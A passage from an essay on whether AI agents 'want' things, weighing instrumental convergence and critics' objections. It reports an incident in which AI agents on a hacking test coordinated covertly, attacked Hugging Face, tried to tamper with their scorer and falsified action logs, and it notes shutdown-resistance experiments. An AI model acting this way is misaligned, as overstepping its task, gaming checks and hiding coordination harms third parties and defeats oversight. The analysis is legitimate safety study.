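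Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of an AI with a "goal slot" separate from its planning ability. Armstrong had likewise said that this picture does not fit neural networks. Belrose and Pope prefer to treat a goal as a convenient description of a pattern in a system's behaviour. If they are right, we can't dismiss an agent's behaviour by saying it has no real goal, because having a goal just means behaving in that way.

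### Do language models want anything?

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar standard in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. It must "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. A companion page, *The Road to Wanting*, gives the example of a wasp trying to get a cricket into its burrow. A wasp that keeps repeating a failed routine seems to be following a script. One that breaks the routine on the fourth attempt and drags the cricket straight in seems to be after a result. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the cleverer wasp may only be following a more complicated script.

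This definition doesn't make it trivially true that advanced AI will want things, because many systems don't meet it. For example, a model that answers one question and stops isn't steering anything. The book also states this definition openly, so readers can't fairly accuse it of concealment.

A blogger at Computational Complexity (2025) objects that a computer has no wants or desires and only follows its instructions. This doesn't address the behavioural definition, since a chess program also only follows instructions and still blocks its opponent's attacks. If no behaviour by a computer could count as wanting, the claim that AI wants nothing can't reassure us about what AI will do. The blogger also complains that the book begins by reasoning *as though* AI has preferences, then treats it as having them and acting in its own self-interest. This is a fair warning, because the definition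 doesn't imply self-interest.

Soares had already responded to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who expected agents would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he notes that the models of the time were poor at long projects and showed little want-like behaviour. He thinks these are much the same fact, since finishing a long project means overcoming one obstacle after another.

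This could have been monster-barring, because nobody can refute "They aren't advanced enough yet" if "advanced" has no fixed meaning. Soares ties the word to a measurable ability, and his reply implies that want-like behaviour should increase as models get better at long tasks. He also says the point seems "almost tautological" to him, which is a weakness. If "wanting" only means persistence at a task, a good long-term planner wants things by definition, but it might want something different for every user. The argument from power-seeking also requires that the system keep pursuing some outcome when its users would like it to stop.

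In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present a theory that data could refute. That may be true of their book's forecast of extinction, which nobody can observe failing until it is too late to matter. Soares's prediction linking long tasks to want-like behaviour is easier to check.

### What agents have done

By 2026 companies were running language models as agents that worked on long tasks with little supervision. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, reviewed these agents' behaviour and wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

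The largest known case came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable".

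About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave, because the 1,200 were a small minority of all the agents running, and the ones that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received impossible tasks.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached it, so they spent days trying to trick or tamper with the scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared infrastructure or login details. Agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators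 saw were small tests that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. That fits the old claim that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. It also counts against Barnett's restated view, at least for agents under this kind of pressure, because the agents pursued a passing score far beyond what anyone had intended.

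The evidence for instrumental convergence is more mixed. Agents with many different hacking tasks sought the same things, as we would expect from Bostrom's thesis: information, access, and other agents' help. But these agents all wanted a passing score, so they are weak evidence about agents whose final goals differ. They also sought access for an immediate purpose, and METR's June statement about long-term power still holds for what the investigators saw.

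The claim about survival fits the evidence worst. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early, because submitting their work would show the others how the scorer behaved. The LessWrong Wiki includes among its pathological cases an AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one, and something similar has now happened without anyone arranging it. Several of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The case suggests that the claim should apply only when an agent expects to do more for its goal by continuing than others would do if it stopped.

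Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, draws a more alarming conclusion. She was struck by how readily agents helped their peers when it did nothing for their own task, and by projects that outlasted the agents that began them. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. This is her judgement, not a finding of the investigation. But the projects do weaken the common reassurance that agents given limited tasks will limit their efforts to match. OpenAI gave each agent a single task with an end, and their joint projects still continued beyond a single run.

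### Monster-barring by critics

Critics of the argument from power-seeking now face the choice that its defenders faced in 2023. They have said that language models don't pursue goals of their own, but some language models seem to do so.

A critic might say that the agents were only role-playing. Models learn from human writing, which is full of conspiracies and heroic sacrifices, and the agents' messages read like it. One greeted the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and Cotra says they pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". This objection could be a reasoned condition. If the agents were continuing a familiar kind of story, they should behave differently when given the same opportunity without cues that suggest such a story, which researchers can test. But if "role-play" covers whatever a language model does, no behaviour could show that a model has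 a goal, and the claim is as empty as Alpha's Perfect Definition. The attack on Hugging Face was real whether or not the agents were role-playing.

Another reply is that the behaviour is an artefact of the test set-up, and in some cases critics have good grounds for saying so. Models that resisted shutdown while solving maths problems stopped resisting once researchers explained how to comply. Critics had identified a specific feature of the set-up as a condition for the behaviour, and changing that feature removed the behaviour. METR likewise put little weight on demonstrations that researchers had staged. It took this position before the July incident, so the position wasn't an excuse for ignoring the incident.

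The same reply is weaker for the July incident, because nobody wrote a prompt to provoke the attack. The set-up did contribute, since the agents were working on a hacking test and many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. A critic could therefore restrict the claim to "language models don't do this when their tasks are possible". This restriction is based on an identifiable cause, and the restricted claim still rules something out. Like other predictions, it also has to pass the fifth test. The condition offers little protection in practice, because companies often can't tell in advance that a task is impossible and will go on giving agents such tasks.

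A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, and that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. This may well be right, but it is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to a single case. Bostrom's point was always that an agent does not need a lust for power to seek the means to its goal. A critic who accepts this explanation can still doubt that such agents would try to take over the world, but can no longer deny that they want things in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares defined.

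People who fear AI can stretch concepts too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos in January that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The phrase suggests that an agent values its own existence, which is more than Bostrom claimed or the shutdown experiments support. It also poorly describes the agents that ended their own runs in July.
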